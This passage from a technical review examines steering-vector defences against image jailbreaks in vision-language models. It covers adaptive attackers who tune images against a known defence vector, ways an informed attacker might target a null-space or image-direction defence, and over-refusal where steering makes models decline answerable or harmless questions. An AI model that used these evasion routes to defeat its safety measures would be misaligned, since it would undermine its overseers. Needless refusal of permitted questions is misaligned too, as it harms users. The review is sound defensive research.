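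The prefix, which involves no steering, accounts for 133 of the 182 attacks prevented. The classifier makes the prefix usable by restoring almost all the general ability that the prefix destroys. Steering prevents nearly three quarters of the remaining attacks, but cleaning the vector accounts for only eight of those it prevents. A plain safety prompt behind the same classifier might be a simple competitor to most steering defences.

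Almost everything depends on the classifier, and its test was easy. It separated attacks from harmless inputs nearly perfectly, scoring at least 0.993 where chance is 0.5, but the harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet. A classifier could do well on this test by recognising blank pictures, text in pictures or tuned noise instead of harm. The MM-Vet scores are a weak test of over-refusal for the same reason. Harmless questions about pictures containing text, or safe questions about dangerous subjects, would test both the classifier and over-refusal harder.

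### Refusing by subject

*Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gate for operators who want a model to answer questions only on certain subjects. The model should decline all other questions, even harmless ones whose answers are in the picture. The method, CR-VLM, learns to do this from 200 questions to answer and 200 to decline.

To find the refusal direction, Yang and colleagues append a fixed refusal to each out-of-scope question, then subtract the average activation without the refusal from the average with it. This works even if the model would never have refused on its own. A small network then learns to move out-of-scope activations along that direction and leave in-scope activations unchanged. It uses a learned gate that should stay near zero for in-scope questions. Another part of the training makes the average changes for the two groups perpendicular,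 and a third ties the refusal to the picture.

In tests on four older models and six choices of permitted subject, CR-VLM refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions, according to human judges. It wrongly refused at most 0.5% of in-scope questions from ScienceQA, but 6% to 10.5% of in-scope mathematics questions from the harder MMMU. A system prompt stating the rule had almost no effect on ScienceQA, where refusal rates were 0% to 2.5%. After fine-tuning on the same 200 examples of each kind, refusal rates varied from 7.5% to 100%, though fine-tuning sometimes beat steering on InstructBLIP.

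Steering did far better than prompting here, at least on models that follow system prompts poorly, but a current model might follow the instruction.

A learned gate can fail easily. In the ablation without the perpendicularity term, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5% to 100% of the questions it was supposed to answer. This is surprising because the network was still trained to leave those activations unchanged. The paper also gives the biology figure, 97.0%, as the result without any of the over-refusal measures, so the ablation may have removed more than one term.

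### Attackers who know the defence

The attack rates so far come from attackers who tuned their images against an undefended model. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows ASTRA's vector, calibration average and strength, and tunes images against the defended model. Averaged over the four pixel limits, the attack rate with ASTRA rose from 11.7% to 18.6% on MiniGPT-4, from 10.4% to 32.5% on LLaVA, and from 11.2% to 61.6% on Qwen2-VL. The Qwen2-VL rate is not far below the 71.5% without a defence.

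Wang and colleagues describe the protection as robust in most cases, which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but not for Qwen2-VL. These rates are also only a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

Zhu and colleagues report this kind of test for NullSteer only on MiniGPT-4, the model on which ASTRA held up best. Qwen2-VL would have been more informative. On MiniGPT-4, at a pixel limit of 64 out of 255, the attack rate was 19.3% with NullSteer, 24.6% with ASTRA and 49.1% without a defence.

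The null-space design also gives an informed attacker a clear target, because an input gets no push if its activation lies entirely within the span of the harmless examples, like the harmful input at (5,0) in the example above. Whether an attacker can reach that span and still get a harmful answer has to be tested. With only eight harmless examples, the span is small, which makes it hard to reach but also leaves most harmless inputs outside the guarantee. Adding examples protects more harmless inputs but also makes the span easier for an attacker to reach.

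## A fifteen-setting audit of safety directions

Each of these defences was tested with its own models, attacks and steering strengths, so one that blocks more attacks may have a better direction or may simply steer more strongly. To try to separate these explanations, Yin, Bodin and colleagues' audit compared three directions on the same requests and at the same strength. It also included a random-direction control and an instruction to ignore the image.

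The audit covers five models: LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. Steering each model at an early, middle or late layer gives fifteen settings. The harmful requests come from FigStep, HADES, MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV.

### Three directions, one step size

For a request $x$, let $h^T(x)$ be the activation with no image, $h^B(x)$ with a harmless image and $h^J(x)$ with a jailbreak image. The two image-induced shifts are

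$$\Delta^B(x) = h^B(x) - h^T(x), \qquad \Delta^J(x) = h^J(x) - h^T(x)$$

The image direction is the average of $\Delta^B$ over many requests, so computing it requires no harmful images. The attack direction is the average of $\Delta^J$ minus the average of $\Delta^B$, which is what jailbreak images add to the effect of having an image. The text refusal direction is the difference in means between text-only requests that the model answers and those it refuses.

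Yin and colleagues call the attack direction "ShiftDC-like" and the text refusal direction "CMRM-like", but neither name fits well. CMRM, from Liu and colleagues, removes the effect of a meaningless image, so it is closest to the image direction. ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, derives its safety direction from harmful and harmless text, which makes it closer to the text refusal direction. ShiftDC also removes only part of each input's own shift, and both methods correct several layers instead of one. The audit therefore ranks directions but provides little evidence about how the two published defences compare.

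To steer, they subtract a step along the chosen direction, with $\hat u$ for the direction scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\|\Delta^B(x)\|\,\hat u$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the step along every direction is as long as the shift that a harmless image causes for that request. Suppose a request has the activation (2,0) as text and (5,4) with an image, whether harmless or not. The shift is (3,4), so the step has length 5. If the image direction is (1,0), subtracting the step gives a steered activation of (0,4). Subtracting a step of the same length along a random direction, (0,1), gives (5,−1).

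Steering in this example moves the first coordinate too far, to 0 instead of its text-only value of 2, because the formula subtracts the shift's whole length even though only part of the shift lies along the image direction.

### Harmless and harmful images move the model the same way

In all fifteen settings, every request's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean cosine was 0.68 for harmless images, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The average shifts for harmless and jailbreak images were nearly parallel at that layer, with a cosine of 0.95, and their cosine was at least 0.75 in every setting. This similarity fits the earlier finding that a blank image is enough to make LLaVA answer many harmful requests.

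Yin and colleagues conclude that the size of the shift along this shared direction separates jailbreak images from harmless ones. They tested two measurements of the activation as detectors, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activation's position along the image direction averaged 0.66, and the length of what remains after removing that direction averaged 0.59. Position scored higher in 12 of the 15 settings.

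That makes it the better of two weak detectors. A probe that used the whole activation averaged 0.99, and projecting out the image direction first hardly changed its score. So nearly all the information that distinguishes the two kinds of image is available elsewhere in the activation, contrary to their claim that it lies along the shared direction. Some of that information may reflect the lettering in many jailbreak images rather than harm.

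### Removing the image direction brings refusals back

The main test used 63 new requests at the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yin and colleagues had selected requests that the model refused as text, so it refused all 63 without an image. With jailbreak images, it refused only 10 (15.9%). Subtracting the image direction raised the refusal rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%.

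The results for all the models show how many percentage points the image direction added to the refusal rate:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2 | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.2 | 28.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 23.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6.2 | 52.1 | 79.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 29.2 | 68.8 | 70.2 |

Random directions changed the rate by between −8.3 and +3.1 points. The image direction beat the control by more than the margin of error in 13 of the 15 settings, or 11 after a correction for running fifteen tests. The four settings that did not pass the corrected test are all early layers, so the result is solid for the middle and late layers.

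It's less clear why the effect grows with depth. The test checks for refusal phrases at the start of the answer. Steering at a late layer acts almost directly on the first word, so it could make an answer open with "I'm sorry" without changing much else. When Zou and colleagues applied ShiftDC to only the last ten layers, the attack rate stayed high.

A random direction is also a fairly easy control to beat. Activations probably vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a random vector with thousands of dimensions lies largely outside them, so steering along it may have little effect on the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) adds a stricter control, a direction computed from the same examples as the chosen direction but with shuffled labels. The chosen direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than the random and shuffled directions did.

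A direction can pass both tests without being specific to safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for traits such as openness, which have no explicit link to refusal, also changed how often jailbreaks succeeded.

### How large is the effect?

For the same model and layer, removing the image direction gives a refusal rate of 61.9% in the main test, 34.9% in the comparison with other defences and 32.5% in a test of different strengths. Over all fifteen settings, the average gain is 41 points in the main test and 22 in the comparison. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower figures to a test set that mixes new requests with those used to compute the direction, but this doesn't explain them, because a direction should work at least as well on the requests it came from.

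A difference in effective strength might. In the strength test, on 40 requests, refusals rose steadily with $\alpha$:

| Strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 10.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The rate rises by 25 points between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ and keeps rising afterwards, although Yin and colleagues describe a plateau in that range. A comparison at $\alpha = 1$ therefore tests the directions where the rate is still changing quickly, and their order could change at another strength.

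These figures also raise doubt about the explanation that steering works by undoing the image's effect. If it did, a strength of about 0.7 should be enough, because on average 68% of a shift lies along the image direction. The right value may be somewhat higher for jailbreak images, which cause larger shifts at this layer. But refusals were still below 18% at 0.75. Most of the recovery came at strengths that probably push the activation past its text-only value, which looks more like ordinary steering towards refusal than a correction.

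### The best choice depends on the model

Among the defences compared, the instruction had the highest average recovery, at 26.7 percentage points. The attack direction recovered 25.9 points, the image direction 21.9 and the text refusal direction 17.1. The random control lost one point.

The instruction's score belongs to an emphatic wording, presented as a critical system message that the model must obey. A plain request to ignore the image recovered only 7.9 points. The averages over the three layers, calculated from the full results, differ widely between models:

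| Points of refusal recovered | Image direction | Attack direction | Text refusal direction | Emphatic instruction | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.2 | 29.5 | 5.6 | 8.2 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13.3 | 28.2 | 14.4 | 9.2 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.4 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.5 | 44.5 | 19.5 | 27.1 | 12.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47.1 | 17.9 | 36.0 | 56.7 | −0.7 |

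The attack direction recovered the most on both LLaVA models and on Qwen2-VL-2B, and an instruction recovered the most on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The image direction, which the audit recommends for LLaVA and Pixtral, did not recover the most on any of these models.

Averaging over layers understates the effect of steering, though, because the directions do little at early layers, where nobody would choose to use them, while an instruction's effect doesn't depend on the choice of layer. At the late layer alone, the attack direction recovered an average of 45 points, against 32 for the image direction, 27 for the emphatic instruction and 26 for the text refusal direction. Steering clearly beats the instruction in this comparison, except on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral.

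An instruction to ignore the image is also a weaker baseline than a safety prompt because it doesn't mention harm or refusal. The audit includes no prompt like AdaShield's, which prevented more attacks on LLaVA than CMRM or ShiftDC did in the rerun by Wei and colleagues.

Averaged over all settings, none of the directions raised the refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench above 30%. The models gave a recognisable refusal to 4.6% of its requests without a defence, 22.0% with the image direction and 28.3% with the attack direction.

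Directions taken from text can also work on images. The text refusal direction raised refusals from 18.8% to 77.1% at Pixtral's middle layer, but had no effect at LLaVA-1.5-7B's middle layer. Its cosine with the image direction was positive in all fifteen settings, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 with a mean of 0.35. Images therefore push these models partly along the same direction from refusing to complying that is found with text.

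The overlap is modest, however. A cosine of 0.35 means only about an eighth of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Yin and colleagues put the probability of getting fifteen positive cosines by chance at about 3 in 100,000, but this treats the three layers tested in each model as independent. Counting each model once raises the probability to about 3 in 100.

### The ability test barely distinguishes them

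The audit recommends the image direction for LLaVA and Pixtral because it appeared not to damage general ability. A defence makes the shortlist for a setting if no other defence both recovers more refusals and reduces accuracy less on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. The emphatic instruction made the shortlist in 9 of 15 settings, the image and attack directions in 7 each, and the text refusal direction in 2.

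The random control also made the shortlist in 2 settings. It recovered at most two points there, but its accuracy happened to be three or four points higher than the unmodified model's. With 98 questions, that is a difference of only three or four answers, so the shortlist partly reflects noise.

A more serious problem with these scores is that the image direction and the text refusal direction have exactly the same accuracy in all fifteen settings, both on the first 98 questions, which are about Chinese culture, and on a second set of 190 in English. The two directions differ and produce different refusal rates, so thirty exact matches are hard to believe. Most likely the test ran one direction under both names, which would leave the other's effect on accuracy unknown.

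The preference for the image direction on Pixtral also depends on the question set. The instruction lowered accuracy by four points on the Chinese set but not at all on the English set, where the image direction lowered it by up to 2.6 points. With the attack direction applied at the late layers, where it worked best, accuracy on the English set stayed within two points of the unmodified model's.

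MMBench doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Such refusals are a real risk because the main version of the method subtracts the direction from every input that contains an image.

### Directions from one model fail in another

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have activations of 5,120 numbers, so a vector from one can be used in the other. Yin and colleagues swapped the models' image directions at the three matching layers, with 20 requests per test. Pixtral's own direction raised its refusal rate from 15–30% to 70–90%, but LLaVA's direction lowered it to 15% or less. LLaVA's own direction raised its refusal rate from 40% to 45–55%, and Pixtral's direction left it at 40%.

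The cosines between the two models' directions ranged from 0.007 to 0.038, about what one would expect from unrelated vectors. This isn't surprising, because training models separately does nothing to align their coordinates, even if they have the same number of them. For example, the thousandth number in a LLaVA activation has no particular connection with the thousandth number in a Pixtral activation.

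A translation between the two spaces might change the result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how to build one for language models. Run both models on the same neutral texts, and fit a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that predict one model's activations from the other's:

$$h_B(x) \approx M h_A(x) + b$$

A steering vector from model A then becomes $M$ times that vector in model B. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) found that steering vectors moved between language models with a fitted rotation as $M$ kept much of their effect. The failed swap therefore shows that each model needs its own vector or a fitted map, but LLaVA and Pixtral may still represent the presence of an image in similar ways.

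Computing a new vector took only 50 to 97 requests with harmless images and a few minutes on one graphics card.

### Who counts as refusing

The scoring method changes the results more than the choice of direction does. By the keyword count, the models refused 11% to 32% of requests with jailbreak images, and removing the image direction added 41 points on average. Yin and colleagues then used another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge the answers. By this measure, the models already refused 81% to 95% with no defence, and steering added only 8 points.

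The two methods gave the same label to just 43% of answers. Yin and colleagues explain that the judge counts soft refusals and deflections as refusals, even though they contain none of the listed phrases. If the judge is right, most of these jailbreaks had already failed before steering, and much of the recovery measured by keywords is a change from polite evasion to an explicit "I'm sorry". If the judge counts too many answers as refusals, the models complied more often than it found, and the steering may have prevented more harm. Human ratings could settle this, but the audit doesn't report any.

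When a judge rather than keywords identified refusals, the image direction still increased them in 14 of the 15 settings and beat the random control in 13. The 8-point gain is also large given that at most 19 points were possible. The comparison between the three directions and the instruction, however, relies only on keywords.

*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) found the same dependence when it compared keyword rules with model judges on defences for vision-language models. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Most values were negative or close to zero.

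Two model judges can also give very different results. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), which tests defences for text-only models, an undefended Llama-3.1-8B resisted 48% of attacks by GPT-4o's labels and 71% by Llama Guard 3's. For one cipher-based attack, the figures were 0% and 100%. The ranking of defences also depended on the judge. CircuitBreaker beat Jailbreak Antidote by 7 points with GPT-4o but trailed it by 20 with Llama Guard. When judges disagree this much, differences of a few points between defences, such as the one between the instruction and the attack direction, mean little.

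The audit also used only requests that the models refused when given as text, so it doesn't cover requests where the text sounds harmless and only the picture is harmful. ShiftDC often failed on those requests with newer models.

The audit also tests only a static attacker, who has no knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knew the image direction could tune an image so that the activation shift it causes mostly avoids that direction. Yin and colleagues leave this test to future work, but ASTRA lost most of its protection on Qwen2-VL when the attacker knew its steering vector.

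### A direction can detect something without controlling it

A researcher who chooses a layer by how well it detects attacks could easily pick a poor one for stopping them. At the late layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, position along the image direction was useless for telling jailbreak images from harmless ones, with a score of 0.45, but subtracting that direction raised the refusal rate by 69 points, more than at either of the other layers. At Pixtral's early layer, position separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but steering raised the refusal rate by only 29 points.

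Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, report a much starker gap in text-only models. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 general-knowledge questions, and trained probes to predict from the activations whether an answer would be wrong. The best probe for each model scored between 0.58 and 0.73. They then steered each model along the difference in means between right and wrong answers, in both directions and at three strengths each. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, direction and strength.

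The result fits the warning by Zou, Phan and colleagues that a direction may track a concept without influencing it, but there are other explanations. Steering one token at one layer may have been too little. Making a model more truthful also can't help it produce a fact it never learned. If steering had made a model admit that it didn't know, the scoring would still have counted the answer as uncorrected.

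The zero is suspicious because Roy and colleagues got the same 0% when the models sampled their answers at random. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 180 of the 500 questions wrongly, and sampling should have corrected a few of those by luck. The steering may have ruined the answers, or it may never have been applied. They don't report whether the steered answers differed from the originals, so the result is weak evidence that such directions can't control a model.

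In a more informative test for vision-language models, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, computed the difference in means between unsafe and safe inputs inside the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. At layer 20, this direction clearly separated the two groups. They then multiplied each activation's component along the direction by up to five, or reversed its sign, for all image tokens in layers 18 to 20. The model still refused 80% to 84% of unsafe inputs, compared with 84% before.

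The same intervention in layers 7 to 10 moved the refusal rate on unsafe inputs anywhere between 6% and 96%, but it didn't make the model better at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones. At the setting where the model refused 96% of unsafe inputs, it also refused 88% of difficult safe ones, up from 32%.

Doubling the component raised refusals of unsafe inputs to 94%, multiplying it by five cut them to 6%, and reversing and tripling it raised them to 96%. If the direction simply controlled caution, strengthening it and reversing it would have opposite effects on refusals. Large changes may instead have disrupted the image features, and Karamat and colleagues ran no random-direction control that could rule this out.

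## Steering a model to abstain when the image does not show the answer

Some questions about an image can't be answered from it. If a photograph gives no clue to a man's job, any definite answer about his job is made up. A model can avoid this hallucination by declining to answer, which is the same kind of behaviour that safety steering induces for harmful requests.

A vector that makes a model say "I can't tell" more often will reduce made-up answers even if it has nothing to do with whether the image shows the answer, just as steering a model towards refusal can stop attacks while also blocking harmless requests. To show that a vector makes the model abstain specifically when evidence is missing, researchers also have to apply it on answerable questions and check that the model still answers them.

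### What the examples contrast

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* derives its steering direction from the model's own refusals and answers. The questions come from MoHoBench and can't be answered from their images, because they need outside context, rest on a false premise, describe things too vaguely, or ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement. The researchers ran InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 of these questions and sorted them by whether the model refused or answered. The direction is the mean activation at the last input token for refused questions minus the mean for answered ones.

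The two sets are matched by category because the models refuse questions with false premises far more often than philosophical questions. Evidence is missing in both sets, which differ in whether the model declined to answer. The vector can therefore reflect missing evidence only indirectly, for example if the model refuses when it detects most clearly that the evidence is missing.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, simulated physical scenes, such as a ball landing on a seesaw, and made 1,404 matched pairs of an answerable and an unanswerable item. The answerable control shows how the scene ends. In the unanswerable version, a wall hides the outcome, the video of a chaotic scene stops before things settle, or the video is intact but the question is ill-posed, such as "What is the weight of the red color?" Their steering direction is the mean activation on unanswerable items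 minus the mean on answerable ones, scaled to length one.

### More refusals, for mixed reasons

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tests its direction on 900 new questions under seven conditions. One condition has no added instruction, and the other six place one of three instructions before or after the question. The three instructions are to refuse if the picture lacks the evidence, to refuse if the request is harmful, and to refuse whatever "should not be answered". The instruction about harm is a deliberate mismatch, because the questions are harmless. A language model then labels each response as an attempted answer, a refusal citing missing evidence, a safety refusal or a generic refusal with no clear reason.

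Steering with this direction raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. The rate of refusals citing missing evidence rose by 1.3 to 13.3 points. But steering also turned answers into generic refusals on 1.7% to 6.1% of questions, and on another 2.0% to 4.9%, the model answered questions it had refused without steering.

A single sentence of instruction did much more. These are the refusal rates with the evidence instruction placed before the question:

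| Model | Unmodified | Vector | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 21.9% | 40.9% | 49.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 31.0% | 65.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 39.9% | 65.0% | 74.7% |

The instruction's refusals were also more often about evidence. Pooling the three models' published counts, 77% of the answers that it turned into refusals became refusals citing missing evidence, compared with 63% for the vector. Among the refusals that the unmodified models already gave, the share was 69%. So the vector's extra refusals were, if anything, slightly less concerned with evidence than the ones the models gave unaided. (The instruction has its own quirks. Moving it after the question lowered refusals by about eight points on the InternVL models and raised them by 15 on Qwen2.5-VL.)

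The pattern across categories also looks as if steering lowers the model's threshold for refusing. Without an instruction, InternVL3-2B already refused over a quarter of the questions that need context and over a quarter of those that rest on a false premise, and steering raised both rates by about 14 percentage points. Before steering, it refused only 1.3% of the subjective questions, though the image can't settle those either, and steering raised that rate by 1.6 points.

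With the random direction and the one from shuffled labels, refusals either stayed the same or fell by up to 3.6 points. The researchers tried only one direction of each kind, under two of the seven conditions. These controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance explains the steering effect, but they can't rule out a general push towards refusal, since the true labels record refusals.

### From impossible questions to hidden outcomes

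Without prompting, models often fail to abstain on TRAPSBench's unanswerable items. GPT-5 Mini abstained on 3% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked first of the 16 models on PECS, the benchmark's combined score, abstained on 49%. Pramono and colleagues argue that models encode that the evidence is missing but that their answers don't reflect this. They trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations for one kind of unanswerable item and tested them on another. The best score was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, and the averages for different kinds of transfer ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The scores hardly changed on items where the model had confidently given an answer.

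These scores are somewhat inflated because Pramono and colleagues used the test results to pick the best layer for each test. Steering better tests whether the model's answers depend on this information.

They added the direction at layer 20 for the answerable controls and subtracted it for the unanswerable items. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rates before steering and after steering at the highest strength, with a prompt that allows "I don't know". Each rate comes from 50 items.

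| Source of the direction | Target | Controls, direction added | Unanswerable items, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-posed questions, wall scenes | Chaotic videos cut short | 18% → 100% | 76% → 4% |
| Ill-posed questions, chaotic scenes | Chaotic videos cut short | 18% → 96% | 76% → 18% |
| Ill-posed questions, wall scenes | Outcome behind a wall | 0% → 48% | 46% → 14% |
| Ill-posed questions, chaotic scenes | Outcome behind a wall | 0% → 4% | 46% → 28% |
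| Outcome behind a wall | Ill-posed questions, chaotic scenes | 18% → 90% | 90% → 60% |
| Chaotic videos cut short | Ill-posed questions, wall scenes | 0% → 2% | 100% → 90% |

The first four rows show that a steering direction derived from questions with unanswerable wording can control whether the model abstains when the visual content it is asked about is hidden. This effect can't come from a visible difference such as the wall, because each ill-posed question and its control use the same video.

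There is less evidence for the reverse. Each ill-posed item shares its control with the corresponding visual item, so the rise from 18% to 90% was measured on ordinary questions about intact videos. Only the last column tests the ill-posed questions themselves. Abstention on those fell by 30 and 10 points, and the 10-point drop represents five items.

Pramono and colleagues take the transfer as a sign of a shared representation of insufficient evidence, but acknowledge that it could also reflect a generic hedging style. The cosine similarity between the wall direction and the direction from ill-posed questions about the same scenes is only 0.25, so the two overlap but are far from identical. The results for the direction from truncated chaotic videos are evidence against hedging as the whole explanation, because steering with it made the model abstain on 70% of the controls for those videos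 but only 2% of the controls for wall scenes. They also show that not every steering vector of that size causes abstention, which partly makes up for the lack of a random-direction control.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect of steering on abstention depended on the prompt. Adding the direction raised abstention on the controls from 11% to 54% when the prompt allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% when it didn't mention abstaining, averaged over eight pairings of source and target. The prompt mattered less in Gemma 4 E4B, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B reached 50% abstention with either prompt.

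### The cost on answerable questions

The rise from 11% to 54% is undesirable because every one of those controls has an answer in the video. Pramono and colleagues don't report what happens when they add the direction on unanswerable items, where abstaining would be right. They show that the direction controls abstention, but not that it improves how well the model judges when to abstain.

Prompting was far more selective on some models. The sentence allowing "I don't know" raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention from 30% to 83% on unanswerable items and from 1.5% to 4.2% on controls. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the steered model, it raised abstention only from 28% to 39% on unanswerable items, and from 1.1% to 8.9% on controls.

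*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* reports no such drawback. None of the steered models refused any of 704 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU, a broad test of questions about images, changed by less than half a point. But the description test is easy to pass, because almost any picture allows some description. The researchers also retrained the models to refuse, and two of the training methods produced refusal rates of 84% to 95% on the unanswerable questions, although up to a third of the responses mixed refusal with an attempted answer. Those models didn't refuse a single description either. A fairer test would use specific questions that the picture does answer, and the paper acknowledges that it has no matched set of these.

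A related experiment includes such a comparison. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) study questions such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. The picture contains the evidence needed to answer, but the question doesn't specify which man. A good response asks for clarification or gives an answer for each man, and the researchers steer towards one of these behaviours on each of two data sets.

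The researchers compute the vector as the average activation for a response that abstains minus the average for a response that picks one man. Because the two responses also differ in length and wording, the main version presents both as options in a multiple-choice question, so the contrasting inputs differ only in the final answer letter. The researchers add the vector at five neighbouring layers.

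Steering alone did little. On ambiguous questions from the clarification set, Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification 3% of the time with the vector, 44% with a prompt and 92% with both. But the combination also triggered the behaviour where nothing was ambiguous. The averages over three models and both data sets, partly calculated from the full results, are:

| Method | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|
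| Prompt only | 61.6% |
| Prompt and vector | 59.0% |
| Prompt and vector, classifier sets the sign | 77.0% |
| Prompt and vector, true label sets the sign | 87.7% |

Half of the questions were ambiguous, so a model that always asked for clarification would score 50%. The vector made the models ask for clarification or list possible interpretations much more often, but no more selectively. With both the prompt and the vector, they did so on 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of unambiguous ones.

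The improvement came from a linear classifier that predicts from Qwen3-VL's activations whether a question is ambiguous. AmbiSteer adds the vector if the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. This changed the two rates to 73.6% and 17.0%. Choosing the sign at random gave only 56.2% appropriate responses, so the vector produces the behaviour but the classifier is needed to choose the sign. The main comparison does not include the obvious alternative of using the prompt only when the classifier predicts ambiguity.

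Listing several readings can also bring hallucination back. A human rater checked 50 responses per model to ambiguous questions from the listing set. In 9 to 16 of each model's responses, the model listed several readings as intended but got facts about the picture wrong.

### Correct answers lost to caution

In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) took 2,000 questions that models can answer from each of VQAv2, GQA and POPE. They told the models to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain if the image lacked sufficient information. They describe the result as safety overriding vision, but the instruction is about whether the image gives enough evidence to answer, not about harmful requests.

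Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the normal prompt. Under the cautious prompt, it abstained on 32% of VQAv2 questions, 28% of GQA questions and 56% of POPE questions. Phi-3-Vision abstained on 36% to 44% of questions, and LLaVA-1.6 on 3% to 13%.

Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the model still has the visual evidence when it abstains. They blurred each picture and measured how much the score of the response's first token changed. The score still changed when the model abstained. This shows that the decision to abstain depends on what the picture contains, but it doesn't show that the model had the correct answer available.

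Their intervention is more informative. They computed a refusal direction as the average activation for abstentions minus the average for answers, both under the cautious prompt, then subtracted it or added it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers:

| Question set | Cautious prompt | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
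| VQAv2 | 63 / 32 / 5 | 81 / 9 / 10 | 51 / 45 / 4 |
| GQA | 53 / 28 / 19 | 63 / 5 / 32 | 45 / 39 / 16 |
| POPE | 41 / 56 / 3 | 68 / 1 / 33 | 34 / 65 / 1 |

On VQAv2, subtracting the direction raised correct answers by 18 points and wrong ones by 5. On GQA, it raised wrong answers by more than correct ones. On POPE, which uses yes/no questions, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about what random guessing would produce. Phi-3-Vision did far better on POPE, with correct answers rising from 55% to 85% and wrong ones falling from 9% to 5%.

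The scoring may explain part of Qwen3-VL's odd POPE result. Gupta and Chakraborty count any response containing "not visible" as an abstention, but when the question is whether the image contains a car, "not visible" is a reasonable way to say no. In one published example, the model's normal answer to that question was "No" and its cautious answer was "Not visible". If many of the abstentions were really denials, the cautious prompt lost fewer correct answers than reported, and suppressing the direction may have turned some correct denials into object hallucinations.

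Adding the direction tests whether it picks out poorly supported answers. Over the three sets, 85% of Qwen3-VL's answers under the cautious prompt were correct. Judging by the change in the totals, about 82% of the answers that disappeared when the direction was added more strongly had been correct. A direction that tracked weak evidence should have removed mainly wrong answers, but this one removed correct and wrong answers in nearly the same proportions as they occurred. Gupta and Chakraborty report no random-direction control.

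### Missing evidence or general reluctance?

These results mostly suggest that steering makes the model more reluctant to answer in general. The TRAPSBench directions are the most likely to carry information about missing evidence, because they come from a contrast in evidence and some of them work across very different kinds of missing evidence. But adding them also made the model decline questions it could have answered.

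Adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it can't by itself distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model can abstain selectively only if the two kinds of question already produce different activations. Suppose it abstains when its position along the steering direction exceeds 5, and answerable questions lie at 2 and unanswerable ones at 4. Adding 2 moves them to 4 and 6, so the model abstains only on the unanswerable ones. Adding 4 moves them to 6 and 8, so it abstains on both.

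Weak steering might therefore be selective even though strong steering isn't, but in TRAPSBench even the weakest steering along the wall direction raised abstention on chaotic controls from 18% to 56%. Researchers could test selectivity directly by adding the same vector at several low strengths to both halves of each of the benchmark's matched pairs and checking whether correct abstentions rise faster than unnecessary ones. Until then, the best evidence for selective abstention comes from AmbiSteer, where a separate classifier decides when to steer.

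## Vectors from text applied to images, and from images to text

Several of the safety methods above compute a direction from text-only requests and apply it to requests with pictures. Their success is weak evidence about vision, because a model refuses in words. A harder test of cross-modal transfer is whether a vector computed from text for a visible property, such as colour or position, changes how the model interprets a picture.

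Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran this test on PaliGemma2 with 3 and 10 billion parameters and on Idefics3-8B. They computed the vectors in the models' text-only backbones (Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each vision-language model starts from its backbone's weights, so the two should still roughly share coordinates, unlike LLaVA and Pixtral in the audit.

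### Three ways to find a concept in text
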